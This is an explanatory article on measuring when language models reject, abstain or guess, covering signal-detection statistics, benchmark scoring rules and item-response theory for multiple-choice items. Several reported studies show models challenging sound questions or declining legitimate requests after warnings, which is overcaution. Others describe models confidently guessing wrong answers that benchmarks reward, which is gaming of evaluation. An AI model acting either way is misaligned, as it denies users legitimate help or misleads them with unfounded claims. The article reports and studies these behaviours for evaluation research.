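*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether telling a model to look for mistakes in questions helps it find them. The questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, and annotators had marked which ones assumed something false. The main experiment gave 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones to Llama 3.1 8B.

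When Wagner simply asked the model to answer, it challenged none of the false premises. After Wagner added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering, the model challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound questions. For example, it wrongly told one user that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Anyone who tested only the false premises would have concluded that the one-sentence instruction had largely solved the problem.

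Wagner also built a filter from the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while reading a question. A simple classifier, trained on other questions from the same collection, used these states to estimate whether the premise was sound. Only the 35% of questions that looked most suspect came with the instruction to check. As a control, Wagner gave the instruction with a random 35% instead. The table adds d′ and c to Wagner's rates for this model and for a second one, Qwen2.5-7B.

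| Model | Questions with the instruction | False premises challenged (H) | Sound questions challenged (F) | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All | 74% | 57% | 0.47 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random 35% | 26% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% chosen by the filter | 42% | 14% | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All | 76% | 78% | −0.07 | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random 35% | 27% | 27% | 0.00 | 0.61 |
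| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% chosen by the filter | 41% | 16% | 0.77 | 0.61 |

When told to check everything, Qwen could not tell the two kinds of question apart, and Llama barely could. The filter lowered the hit rate but raised sensitivity. Any procedure that issues fewer challenges will reduce false alarms, so the random control is an important comparison. Random selection also reduced false alarms, but it discarded correct and mistaken challenges alike.

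With 120 questions of each kind, each d′ is uncertain by about 0.35 either way. The gain for Llama on its own could therefore be chance, but the gain for Qwen is too large for that. Wagner's AUROC figures for Llama also fit the pattern. When the model had to say outright whether a question's premise was sound, its answers gave an AUROC of 0.65, and the classifier reached 0.73. The formula above converts the d′ values of 0.47 and 0.88 to AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.73.

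Wagner concludes that the instruction "moves the model's threshold, not its knowledge". Comparing results with and without the instruction cannot establish this alone, because a model's sensitivity cannot be measured when it challenges nothing. The low AUROC is stronger support, since it does not depend on how willing the model was to challenge.

The test contained equal numbers of sound and false premises, but only about a quarter of the questions in the original collection had a false premise. Among 1,000 questions in that proportion, Llama with the instruction would make 185 justified challenges and about 428 mistaken ones. With the filter it would make 105 of each. The filter thus raises the share of challenges that are justified from 30% to 50%, well short of the tripling that Wagner reports. Even a justified challenge may give the wrong reason. An automatic comparison with the annotators'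 corrections confirmed only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises.

Research on other kinds of refusal also finds that instructions mostly move the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight families of instructions. Every model was more inclined to refuse when told to prioritise refusing (average c of 0.30) than when told to prioritise answering (0.55). Sensitivity changed less on average, and it rose for some models and fell for others.

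A warning can even reduce sensitivity. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent models false notices, such as fraudulent demands for payment, and matching legitimate ones. After a warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on 7% of the false notices, down from 29%, but it also handled fewer legitimate notices correctly, 48% instead of 89%. If every failure to act counts as a rejection, H rose from 71% to 93% and F from 11% to 52%, so c fell from 0.34 to −0.76 and sensitivity (d′) from 1.78 to 1.43.

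*Represented but misread* (2026) suggests that stating the keyed share in the prompt would not reliably put every model on an equal footing. In the study, models judged which of two classes a text belonged to and were told how common each class was. Models that had only learned to predict text adjusted their judgements too little. After further training, two of the three models adjusted them too much, by an amount that depended on the wording. The study describes the threshold as a property of the model together with the prompt, so a value of c measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

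### Models that reject too little

Without an instruction to check, models tend to have the opposite problem. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests whether models notice flaws in requests for recommendations. Each request comes with some information about the user and a list of products, books, films, news articles or local businesses. In one matched pair, the sound request asks which of two volleyball knee pads has the lower price in the catalogue. The flawed one asks which is in a two-hour flash sale at a nearby shop, and the catalogue cannot show that.

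Eleven models answered 400 such pairs, giving 4,400 replies to each kind of request. They detected 2,176 of the flaws (49.45%) and wrongly criticised 24 of the sound requests (0.55%). Pooled across models, d′ is about 2.5 and c is about 1.3. Wagner's questions and these requests differ too much to compare sensitivity directly, but the errors clearly run in opposite directions. Llama under instruction challenged more than half of the sound questions, whereas nearly all of these models' errors were missed flaws.

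The requests come in pairs, so Chen and colleagues could also count how often a model handled both versions correctly. It did so in 2,158 of 4,400 cases (49.05%). A model that always objects or never objects would score zero on this measure, but one that objects at random half of the time would score 25%. A tester should therefore also count how often a model criticises the sound version and accepts the flawed one. The published totals imply that this happened only six times.

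The models' written reasoning gives some direct evidence of reluctance. Chen and colleagues compared the reasoning of seven models with their final answers on the full benchmark of 4,623 flawed requests. In about 79% of replies, the reasoning identified a flaw in the request, but 27% of those replies did not mention it in the final answer. That share was 73% for requests that left out necessary information. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the reasoning raised unfounded doubts about sound requests, so some of the unmentioned flaws may have been among many suspicions the model raised.

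Reluctance to object probably doesn't explain all of the missed flaws. On average, the 11 models detected the flaw in 77% of requests that relied on unavailable information but in only 10% of those that left something out. Differences this large make the assumption of equal spread hard to defend, so the pooled d′ is only a rough summary. It doesn't show that the models would find nearly all of the flaws if they were more willing to object.

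A low hit rate can easily lead to the wrong diagnosis, as in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), which tested a small on-device language model. The model declined or corrected 30.9% of 110 questions with false premises and refused 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. The paper concludes that the model fails to recognise when it should not answer, but these rates give a d′ of about 2 and a c of about 1.5, which fit a model that distinguishes the two kinds of question fairly well and rarely acts on the difference. The answerable questions were not matched to the false-premise ones, so the two sets may have been easy to tell apart for superficial reasons.

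### Whether training improves sensitivity

Tam and colleagues tried to remove the weakness through training. They took questions from MMLU's training set and made three versions of each: the original, one with NOTA as the key and one with NOTA as a distractor. They then trained Llama 3 8B using supervised fine-tuning, which taught it to imitate correct replies, and direct preference optimisation, which taught it to prefer correct replies to incorrect ones. The comparison model was trained only on questions without NOTA.

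| MMLU items | Comparison model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.632 | 0.625 | 0.636 |
| NOTA-keyed | 0.285 | 0.495 | 0.577 |
| NOTA-distractor | 0.641 | 0.550 | 0.547 |

Preference optimisation doubled the score on items where "none of the above" (NOTA) was correct and did not lower the score on standard items, but accuracy fell by more than nine points when NOTA was wrong. The same thing happened on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions that the models had not trained on. The score rose from 0.182 to 0.389 when NOTA was correct and fell from 0.390 to 0.300 when it was wrong.

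Whether this counts as progress depends on the keyed share. The MMLU figures give these overall scores:

| Keyed share | Comparison model | Preference optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.463 | 0.562 |
| 25% | 0.552 | 0.555 |
| 10% | 0.605 | 0.550 |

A tester could report a large improvement, no change or a decline from the same answers. Under WiCkeD's rule, which makes rejecting every option correct on about a quarter of items, the scores would have shown almost none of the change.

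Some of the fall on items where NOTA is a distractor reflects the loss of a guessing advantage rather than a loss of ability. Tam and colleagues found that the comparison model avoided NOTA, which raised its chance of guessing correctly on these items from 25% to 33%. Training removed that advantage. It may also have taught the model that NOTA is often right, since NOTA was the correct answer in half of the versions that offered it. That share was calculated before Tam and colleagues discarded questions on which the model's sample answers were all right or all wrong.

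We can't tell from these scores whether sensitivity improved, because accuracy counts false alarms together with other errors. If the comparison model wrongly chose NOTA on 5% of the NOTA-distractor items and the trained model on 25%, d′ fell from 1.08 to 0.87. If the comparison model did so on 15% instead, d′ rose from 0.47 to 0.87. Testers can avoid this uncertainty by recording which wrong option a model chose.

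Training can avoid such a trade-off. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), one trained model identified the flaw in all 40 rated replies to claims with defective evidence, such as a survey distorted by non-response. It wrongly refused only 3 of 281 well-supported claims (1.1%), while the model in another arm of the experiment refused 91.1% of them. The first model's result may not carry over to new material, because all but five of the well-supported claims came from the same distribution as the training data.

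## Scoring answers, rejections and "I don't know"

Hit rates and false-alarm rates are calculated by classing every response as either a rejection or an answer, but a test-taker can also say "I don't know". That response makes no claim about the options, whereas "None of these is right" does, and is false if one of them is correct. If a question asks for the symbol for gold and offers only Ag, Fe and Cu, a chemist should say "None of these is right" and someone who has never studied chemistry should say "I don't know".

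Many tests have only one response for both "no valid answer exists" and "I don't know". Kim and Jung let models pick an option or reply ABSTAIN, which scored 0. After they removed the right option, 0 was the highest possible score, and a program that always replied ABSTAIN could have reached it without doing any mathematics. GPT-5 picked a wrong option on 11.6% of these questions and lost a point each time, so it would have scored lower than that program. The points alone therefore don't show whether a model recognised that no option was right or just didn't know the answer. Kim and Jung's results for questions that models always solved when the right option was included avoid this problem.

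The medical test in *Jev in Medicine* includes both "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" as options. Jev chose "None of the above" on 62 of the 115 questions where that was the correct answer (53.9%), but chose "I don't know or cannot answer" on only 17 of the 162 where that was correct (10.5%). It chose "None of the above" on another 41 of those 162. A test that treated the two options as one would have credited Jev with 58 of the 162 (36%).

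Models also use the two phrases differently. In one experiment in *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several right options, three small models selected options until they chose one that meant "stop". They tended to select too many options when that option read "I don't know" instead of "none of the above", and Llama 3 8B's share of questions answered exactly right was 17.6% with "I don't know" and 19.9% with "none of the above". The models may not have been avoiding an admission of ignorance, since "none of the above" describes the remaining options more accurately once all the right ones have been selected.

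### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns r points, a wrong one loses w, and abstaining scores 0. If a test-taker's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

pr − (1 − p)w

which is above zero only if

p > w/(r + w)

This is the break-even confidence. Kim and Jung used r = 4 with three penalties, and the last row adds a much harsher penalty for comparison.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (w) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
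| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1/9 (11%) |
| 1 | 1/5 (20%) |
| 2 | 1/3 (33%) |
| 36 | 9/10 (90%) |

With the smallest penalty, even a blind guess would lose no points on average for a model that still assumed one of the nine remaining options was right.

A tester can also give credit for abstaining. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) set separate values for right answers, wrong answers and refusals. If a right answer earns *r* points, a wrong answer loses *w* and abstaining earns *a*, the break-even confidence is (*a* + *w*)/(*r* + *w*). A rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for abstaining therefore sets the same 75% threshold as one that gives 1, −3 and 0.

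### Formula scoring in human exams

Examiners have long used penalties to discourage guessing. Under formula scoring, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer on an item with k options loses 1/(k − 1). With four options the penalty is 1/3, so a blind guess is worth 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0 on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists exams that penalise wrong answers or give partial credit for blanks, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. But NEET gives 4 marks for a right answer and deducts only 1 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options still gains a quarter of a mark on average.

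One objection to formula scoring is that few guesses are completely blind. A student who can rule out one of four options gains 1/9 of a point on average by guessing among the other three. If the penalty deters her from guessing, she will score lower on average than a student who knows no more but guesses. The score then partly measures boldness, which is construct-irrelevant variance in Messick's sense.

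The formula also assumes that wrong answers come from guessing, but many come from false beliefs. A student who is sure that gold's symbol is Go will choose "none of the above" (NOTA) whatever the penalty.

Finally, the formula doesn't change the ranking when everyone answers every item. With R right answers on n items, the score is R − (n − R)/(k − 1) = (kR − n)/(k − 1), which rises in step with R. The ranking can change only when some people leave blanks, which is also when differences in willingness to guess matter. Defenders of the formula can still reply that it removes the reward for filling in the rest of the paper at random.

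### The case against right-or-wrong grading

Most language-model benchmarks have no penalty, so w is 0 and any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. In their example, a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. They argue that models keep stating falsehoods confidently because developers optimise them for these benchmarks. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

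"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. It proposes that existing benchmarks include a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%. The paper favours changing the main benchmarks over adding new hallucination tests, because a few extra tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

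The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it does not show how much benchmarks contribute to models' guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) agrees that four leading benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, but notes that a new scoring rule changes the training signal only where a benchmark is also used as training data.

The proposal also leaves unclear how to score rejections. Its instruction mentions answers and "I don't know", so a grader could count "Einstein won only one Nobel Prize" as a right answer, an error or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy", but they consider it better than sorting them into just right and wrong.

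### How benchmarks with penalties treat rejection

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 factual questions, adding a point for each right answer and deducting one for each wrong answer. GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, which works out to a score of about −10 on a scale from −100 to 100. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, although its accuracy was 36%. A model that abstained every time would have scored 0 and ranked fourth.

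Every question in this benchmark is supposed to have one definite answer, so the benchmark cannot measure correct rejection. The grading model's instructions have no category for rejection either. If a model wrongly objected that a question rested on a false premise, the grader would have to choose between "incorrect", which loses the model a point, and "not attempted", which doesn't.

*CRAG* (2024) tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before answering. It gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for a missing one and −1 for an incorrect one. Some of its questions have false premises, but a request for clarification counts as a missing answer, as does "I don't know". If a question mentions Einstein's second Nobel Prize, a system that replies "Einstein won only one Nobel Prize" could therefore earn the full point, while one that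 asks "Which second prize do you mean?" gets 0, even if it detected the same false premise.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 80%. For 18 of its 1,000 questions, the documents supplied do not contain the answer. Any answer to these questions loses 4 points, even if it is true, because the system should rely on the documents. Declining to answer scores 0, whether the system recognised that the answer was missing or just failed to find one.

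| System | Declined when the documents lacked the answer | Declined when they contained it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CustomGPT.ai | 83% | about 10% |
| OpenAI | 78% | about 2% |
| Gemini | 2% | about 0.2% |

The last column is calculated from the published totals. CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI are too close to rank on the 18 unanswerable questions, but OpenAI's system declined far fewer of the answerable ones. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product was the only one of the three not told to decline when the documents lacked an answer.

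### A scoring rule for three responses

A tester can directly reward recognising that no valid answer exists by scoring rejection and "I don't know" differently. In this scheme, a right response earns 1 point and any false claim loses w points.

| Response | Sound item | Invalid item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right option | 1 | Not available |
| A wrong option | −w | −w |
| "None is right" | −w | 1 |
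| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The next table applies this to five invented test-takers. Half of the items are invalid, and the valid ones have four options. Three of the test-takers know 60% of the material. On those items they find the right option or notice that it is missing, but they differ in what they do on the other 40%. The figures are average points per item. For comparison, the second column of scores gives 0 for both rejection and abstention and deducts 1 for a wrong option.

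| Test-taker | Right or wrong (w = 0) | Rejection merged with abstention | Three responses, w = 1 | Three responses, w = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always rejects | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows 60%, always picks an option | 0.35 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −1.60 |
| Knows 60%, rejects when unsure | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Knows 60%, says "I don't know" when unsure | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

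The last test-taker is calibrated and makes a claim only when she has good grounds for it. Right-or-wrong grading scores her below the test-taker who rejects when unsure. The merged rule gives them the same score, with no credit for noticing that an item has no valid answer. A penalty of 1 also leaves them level, because half the items are invalid and an uninformed rejection is therefore right half the time. Only the penalty of 3 puts the calibrated test-taker ahead.

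More generally, if a share u of the items is invalid, blind rejection gains points on average unless the penalty for a false rejection, w, is at least u/(1 − u). The penalty should therefore be above 1/3 when a quarter of the items are invalid, above 1 when half are, and above 3 when three quarters are. A correct rejection should earn as much as choosing a right option, and "I don't know" should earn nothing on either valid or invalid items. A tester who considers accepting a wrong option more dangerous than rejecting a right one can separately raise the penalty for accepting a wrong option.

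The rule also limits what misinformed students can gain. The student who thinks gold's symbol is "Go" earns 1 point when Au is missing and loses w points when it is present, so she has no net gain over a matched pair if w is 1 or more.

### Whether models adjust to a stated penalty

A scoring rule can measure a model's behaviour without changing it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become more cautious when the prompt states a higher penalty for wrong answers. Its framework, RiskEval, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a deduction of up to 100 for a wrong answer. When the deduction is 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The questions came from three benchmarks, the hardest of which was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects.

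The models' abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty rose, and telling the models to use their own confidence when deciding made little difference. The researchers then decided for the models whether to abstain, by applying the break-even threshold to each model's stated confidence. The table gives results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and adjusted for the size of the penalty.

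| Model | Model's own decisions | Threshold applied to its stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.853 | −0.169 |

The researchers conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty well but fail to act on those estimates. The failure to act is clear, but on this benchmark the estimates were poor too. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91% and differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points. All ten models scored below zero even with the external threshold, so each would have done better by never answering.

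Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of the wording, and found that the wording made models abstain more without making them follow the threshold. The main experiment used 12 versions of small open models and questions that all had answers. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although abstention should have risen.

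Poor confidence estimates can't explain all of this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037.

Larger models may respond somewhat better. Kalai's team published a new version of their paper in *Nature* in 2026. Moon reports that the four frontier models in its case study abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored lower than a model that always abstained.

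A penalty seems to work better in training than in a prompt. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found that stating a penalty in the prompt had little effect on frontier models. They therefore trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a deduction for a wrong answer. Different deductions produced models with different levels of caution, and models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model meant to adapt to any penalty. But the reward has no separate value for rejection.

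## Distractor analysis and item response models

None of these scoring rules distinguishes one wrong option from another. If an item asks for gold's symbol and Au is not among the options, a test-taker who picks Ag loses as many points as one who picks Fe. But if 40% of a class picks Ag and nobody picks Fe, the item is hard only because of Ag. Distractor analysis looks at who picks each wrong option, and item response models describe how those choices change with ability.

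### Which distractors work

By the usual rule, a distractor works if at least 5% of test-takers choose it and those who do tend to be weaker. Examiners check the second condition with the point-biserial correlation between choosing the distractor and the test score, which should be negative. Testa and colleagues give an example item with three distractors.

| | Distractor A | Distractor B | Distractor C |
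| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share who chose it | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| Correlation, compared with everyone else | −0.22 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| Correlation, compared with those who chose the key | −0.28 | −0.15 | −0.24 |

A works, and C fails because too few students chose it. B is popular, but the students who chose it did slightly better on the test than everyone else. This can happen on a hard item, where "everyone else" includes many students who chose another wrong option. The last row compares the students who chose B only with those who got the item right, and on that comparison B works too. Testa's team analysed 635 distractors in a statistics exam. They found that 68.5% worked when the students who chose them were compared with everyone else, and 73.2% worked when those students were compared only with the ones who got the item right.

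Distractors in medical exams often don't work. Chen, Harman and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of 3- and 4-option multiple-choice items*, analysed two exams for anaesthetists in specialist training, each with 150 four-option items. All three distractors worked in only 8% of the items in one exam and 4% in the other. These figures are low partly because of the 5% rule, which counts a distractor as working only if at least 5% of candidates choose it. When 95% choose the key, only 5% are left for all three distractors. The researchers therefore also used a threshold of 0.1 × (1 − p), where p is the share who chose the key. For an item with a p of 0.95, a distractor then needs only 0.5%. Under this rule, 18% and 13% of the items had three working distractors. Language models often get more than 95% of sound items right, so nearly every distractor would fail the 5% rule if it were applied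 to their answers.

*Relations of the Number of Functioning Distractors With the Item Difficulty Index* describes a 200-item exam that 400 people took. The mean discrimination index was 0.23 for items with one working distractor and 0.51 for items with three. The items with one working distractor were also easier (a mean p of 0.75 compared with 0.56), which probably explains some of the difference in discrimination.

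### Distractors after answer removal

After answer removal, a student who judges each option separately has to reject every distractor, as in discrete-option testing, so the distractors alone decide how hard the item is. If she accepts the three distractors with probabilities f₁, f₂ and f₃, her chance of rejecting them all is

(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)

If a test-taker has an independent 2% chance of accepting each of three distractors, she rejects all three 94% of the time. If one of those chances rises to 40%, she rejects all three only 58% of the time. One tempting distractor is therefore enough to make rejection hard, and adding weak ones has little effect.

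Statistics from the original item don't show how tempting a distractor will be once the correct answer is removed. Only 3% of students may choose Ag when Au is also an option, but many more may choose it when Au is removed. The tester therefore needs to repeat the distractor analysis on the altered item. In a NOTA-distractor item, the analysis should also cover "none of the above" (NOTA). If the strongest students choose NOTA, the key may be wrong.

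*AQUA-Bench* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) tested how much the distractors matter for models that listen to audio. A typical item plays a dog barking and asks which animal is making the sound. In the missing-answer version, the options are other animals and NOTA. The mismatched version keeps the same recording and question but takes its distractors from an unrelated category, such as colours, emotions or professions. Kuan and Lee scored each model only on items whose original version it had answered correctly, so failing to recognise the bark can't explain much of the result. For five of the 19 systems tested, the table gives the percentage of those items on which each system chose NOTA.

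| Model | Animals: missing | Animals: mismatched | Voices: missing | Voices: mismatched | Instruments: missing | Instruments: mismatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 51.0 | 86.1 | 29.4 | 87.2 | 7.6 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 82.0 | 16.2 | 71.8 | 37.5 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 20.5 | 83.6 | 7.2 | 87.1 | 22.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, with reasoning | 59.1 | 91.6 | 51.8 | 94.0 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
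| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The benchmark also has a fourth, more varied set of audio questions. Across 19 systems and four sets, the missing answer was the harder case in 62 of 76 comparisons and the easier one in 12, with two ties. Some of the 12 exceptions are weak evidence. For example, the model LTU did better on missing animals (61.1%) than on mismatched options (38.9%), but it had recognised only 5% of the animals, and its percentages are consistent with 11 and 7 out of 18 recordings. Audio Flamingo 3 almost never chose NOTA in the three sets above, so its scores there can't be used to assess the distractors.

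Kuan and Lee do not report how often the models chose "none of the above" (NOTA) when the right option was present, so a readiness to choose it may have inflated the scores. That readiness alone can't explain why GPT-4o-Audio rejected 87.2% of the mismatched instrument items but only 7.6% of the others, because both sets offered NOTA. But a model can reject "happy" as the name of an instrument without listening to the recording, so a high score on the mismatched items shows only that it can recognise what kind of answer the question needs.

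Miyai and colleagues found the same difference with images. Their models are now old, but one of their training experiments is still informative. They trained copies of LLaVA-NeXT-34B, each on solvable questions plus one kind of unsolvable question, then tested each copy on the other kinds.

| Unsolvable questions used in training | Missing answers recognised | Mismatched options recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
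| Missing answer | 73.9% | 96.4% |
| Mismatched options | 46.7% | 96.1% |
| Wrong image | 55.8% | 94.7% |

Any of the three kinds of training was enough to teach recognition of mismatched options, but only training on missing answers brought recognition of missing answers above 56%. Miyai's team regard mismatched options as a simpler version of the missing-answer problem, so a tester who uses them because they are easy to produce will overestimate how well a model notices that a plausible list lacks the right answer.

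### The two-parameter logistic model

Distractor analysis describes one group of test-takers, and its results change if a stronger group takes the test. Item response theory tries to separate the item from the group by placing both on one scale. In the two-parameter logistic model, a person with ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises around b. By convention, ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a is 1.5 and b is 0.5, a person with an ability of −1 succeeds about 10% of the time, and one with an ability of 2 about 90%.

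Two further parameters allow for lucky guesses and careless mistakes:

P = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the lower limit that the weakest test-takers approach, and d is the upper limit that the strongest approach. When c = 0 and d = 1, this reduces to the two-parameter model.

The results of fitting such a curve carry over to another group only under certain conditions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists them: the model must have the right number of ability dimensions, each item must fit the model, answers must be independent of one another at a given ability, and items must behave the same way in different groups. Adding a "none of the above" option can violate any of these conditions.

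The estimates also require many test-takers. *Effectiveness of Options in Multiple-choice Items* fitted a curve with a floor to eight reading items, with and without NOTA, using only 142 students' answers. Mean difficulty fell from 1.54 to 0.91 with NOTA, but the standard errors for several items were above 1. According to the abstract, NOTA increased guessing, although the mean floor fell from 0.19 to 0.18.

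### A curve for every option

A right-or-wrong curve does not use the information about which distractor a person chose. In 1972 Bock proposed the nominal response model, which gives each option k its own slope aₖ and intercept cₖ:

P(k) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ)/Σⱼ exp(aⱼθ + cⱼ)

The sum in the denominator covers all the options, so making one more attractive takes test-takers from all the others. An option's intercept sets how attractive it is to a person of average ability, and its slope sets how that attraction changes as ability rises. If Ag appeals to students who half remember their chemistry, its curve rises with ability at first and then falls as stronger students choose the key.

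In this model, as ability rises, the probability of choosing the option with the largest slope always increases, the probability of choosing the one with the smallest slope always decreases, and the probability of choosing any other option rises to a single peak and then falls. No option can become less popular and then more popular again as ability rises, but "none of the above" may follow that pattern. The strongest students may choose it because they have refuted the other options, and the weakest because they recognise nothing on the list, while students in the middle choose a tempting distractor.

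Thissen and Steinberg's *A Response Model for Multiple Choice Items* (1984) can describe this pattern because it adds a hidden group of people who don't know the answer. Nobody observes who belongs to this group. Its members spread themselves over the visible options, with a share qₖ choosing option k:

P(k) = [exp(aₖθ + cₖ) + qₖ exp(a₀θ + c₀)]/Σⱼ exp(aⱼθ + cⱼ)

The subscript 0 stands for the hidden group, which the sum in the denominator now includes. The shares qₖ add up to 1.

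Consider the gold item with NOTA as the key and these invented values:

| | Hidden group | Ag | Fe | Cu | NOTA (key) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Intercept | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Share of the hidden group that picks it | – | 15% | 15% | 15% | 55% |

Ag is the tempting distractor, and more than half of the test-takers who have no idea of the answer choose NOTA. The formula then gives the choices below. The last column shows the two-parameter curve that best fits the NOTA column when the five ability levels are weighted by a normal distribution.

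| Ability (θ) | Ag | Fe or Cu | NOTA | NOTA, according to the two-parameter curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 19% | 30% | 51% | 20% |
| −1 | 33% | 30% | 37% | 30% |
| 0 | 48% | 26% | 26% | 43% |
| 1 | 24% | 11% | 65% | 56% |
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 93% | 69% |

The weakest students get this item right twice as often as average ones, but the fitted curve doesn't show this. Its a of about 0.54 and b of about 0.54 make the item look rather weak but otherwise normal. A floor for guessing would bring the curve closer to the first row, but no curve that only rises can reproduce the dip in the middle.

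A tester can see the dip without fitting any model by sorting test-takers into ability groups and plotting the share of each group that chose each option. *How Much g Is in the Distractor?* (Forthmann, Förster and colleagues, 2020) describes these trace line plots as part of ordinary distractor analysis. The plot is often the only practical choice, because a four-option item needs two parameters in the two-parameter model, six in Bock's model and eleven in Thissen and Steinberg's.

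### Nested logit models

In Bock's model the test-taker compares all the options at once. But many people work out an answer first and compare the options only if they get stuck. Nested logit models, which Suh and Bolt introduced in 2010, follow this order. A logistic curve first gives the chance P of a correct response. A version of Bock's model then divides the remaining 1 − P among the distractors:

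P(v) = (1 − P) × exp(aᵥθ + cᵥ)/Σⱼ exp(aⱼθ + cⱼ)

where v is a distractor and the sum covers only the distractors.

In *Same Test, Better Scores*, Storme, Myszkowski and colleagues (2019) compared the approaches on a test of 20 logical series that 2,949 job applicants took online. Nested logit models fitted the answers better than Bock's model. The nested logit models also measured ability more reliably than curves based only on right and wrong answers, especially among weaker applicants, who make the most mistakes and so provide the most information about distractors.

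That result may not carry over to NOTA-keyed items. Storme's team point out that in a nested logit model, the appeal of the distractors has no direct effect on the chance of a correct response. That assumption is reasonable for a logical series that the applicant can complete before looking at the options. But when NOTA is the key, a test-taker gets the item right only by resisting the distractors, so it is more natural to assume that all the options compete. Nested models are better suited to items where NOTA is a distractor, because they show whether the people who wrongly choose NOTA are stronger or weaker than those who make other mistakes. These models need large samples, and Forthmann's team consider them impractical with about 200 people.

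### Testing whether NOTA changes an item

An item shows differential item functioning when people of equal ability in two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Examiners usually compare groups such as men and women, but the method can also test the effect of adding a "none of the above" (NOTA) option. The tester gives the original item to a random half of the test-takers and the NOTA version to the other half. Everyone also answers the same unchanged items, which puts both halves on the same ability scale. If the two versions have different response curves, adding NOTA has changed how test-takers of the same ability perform on the item.

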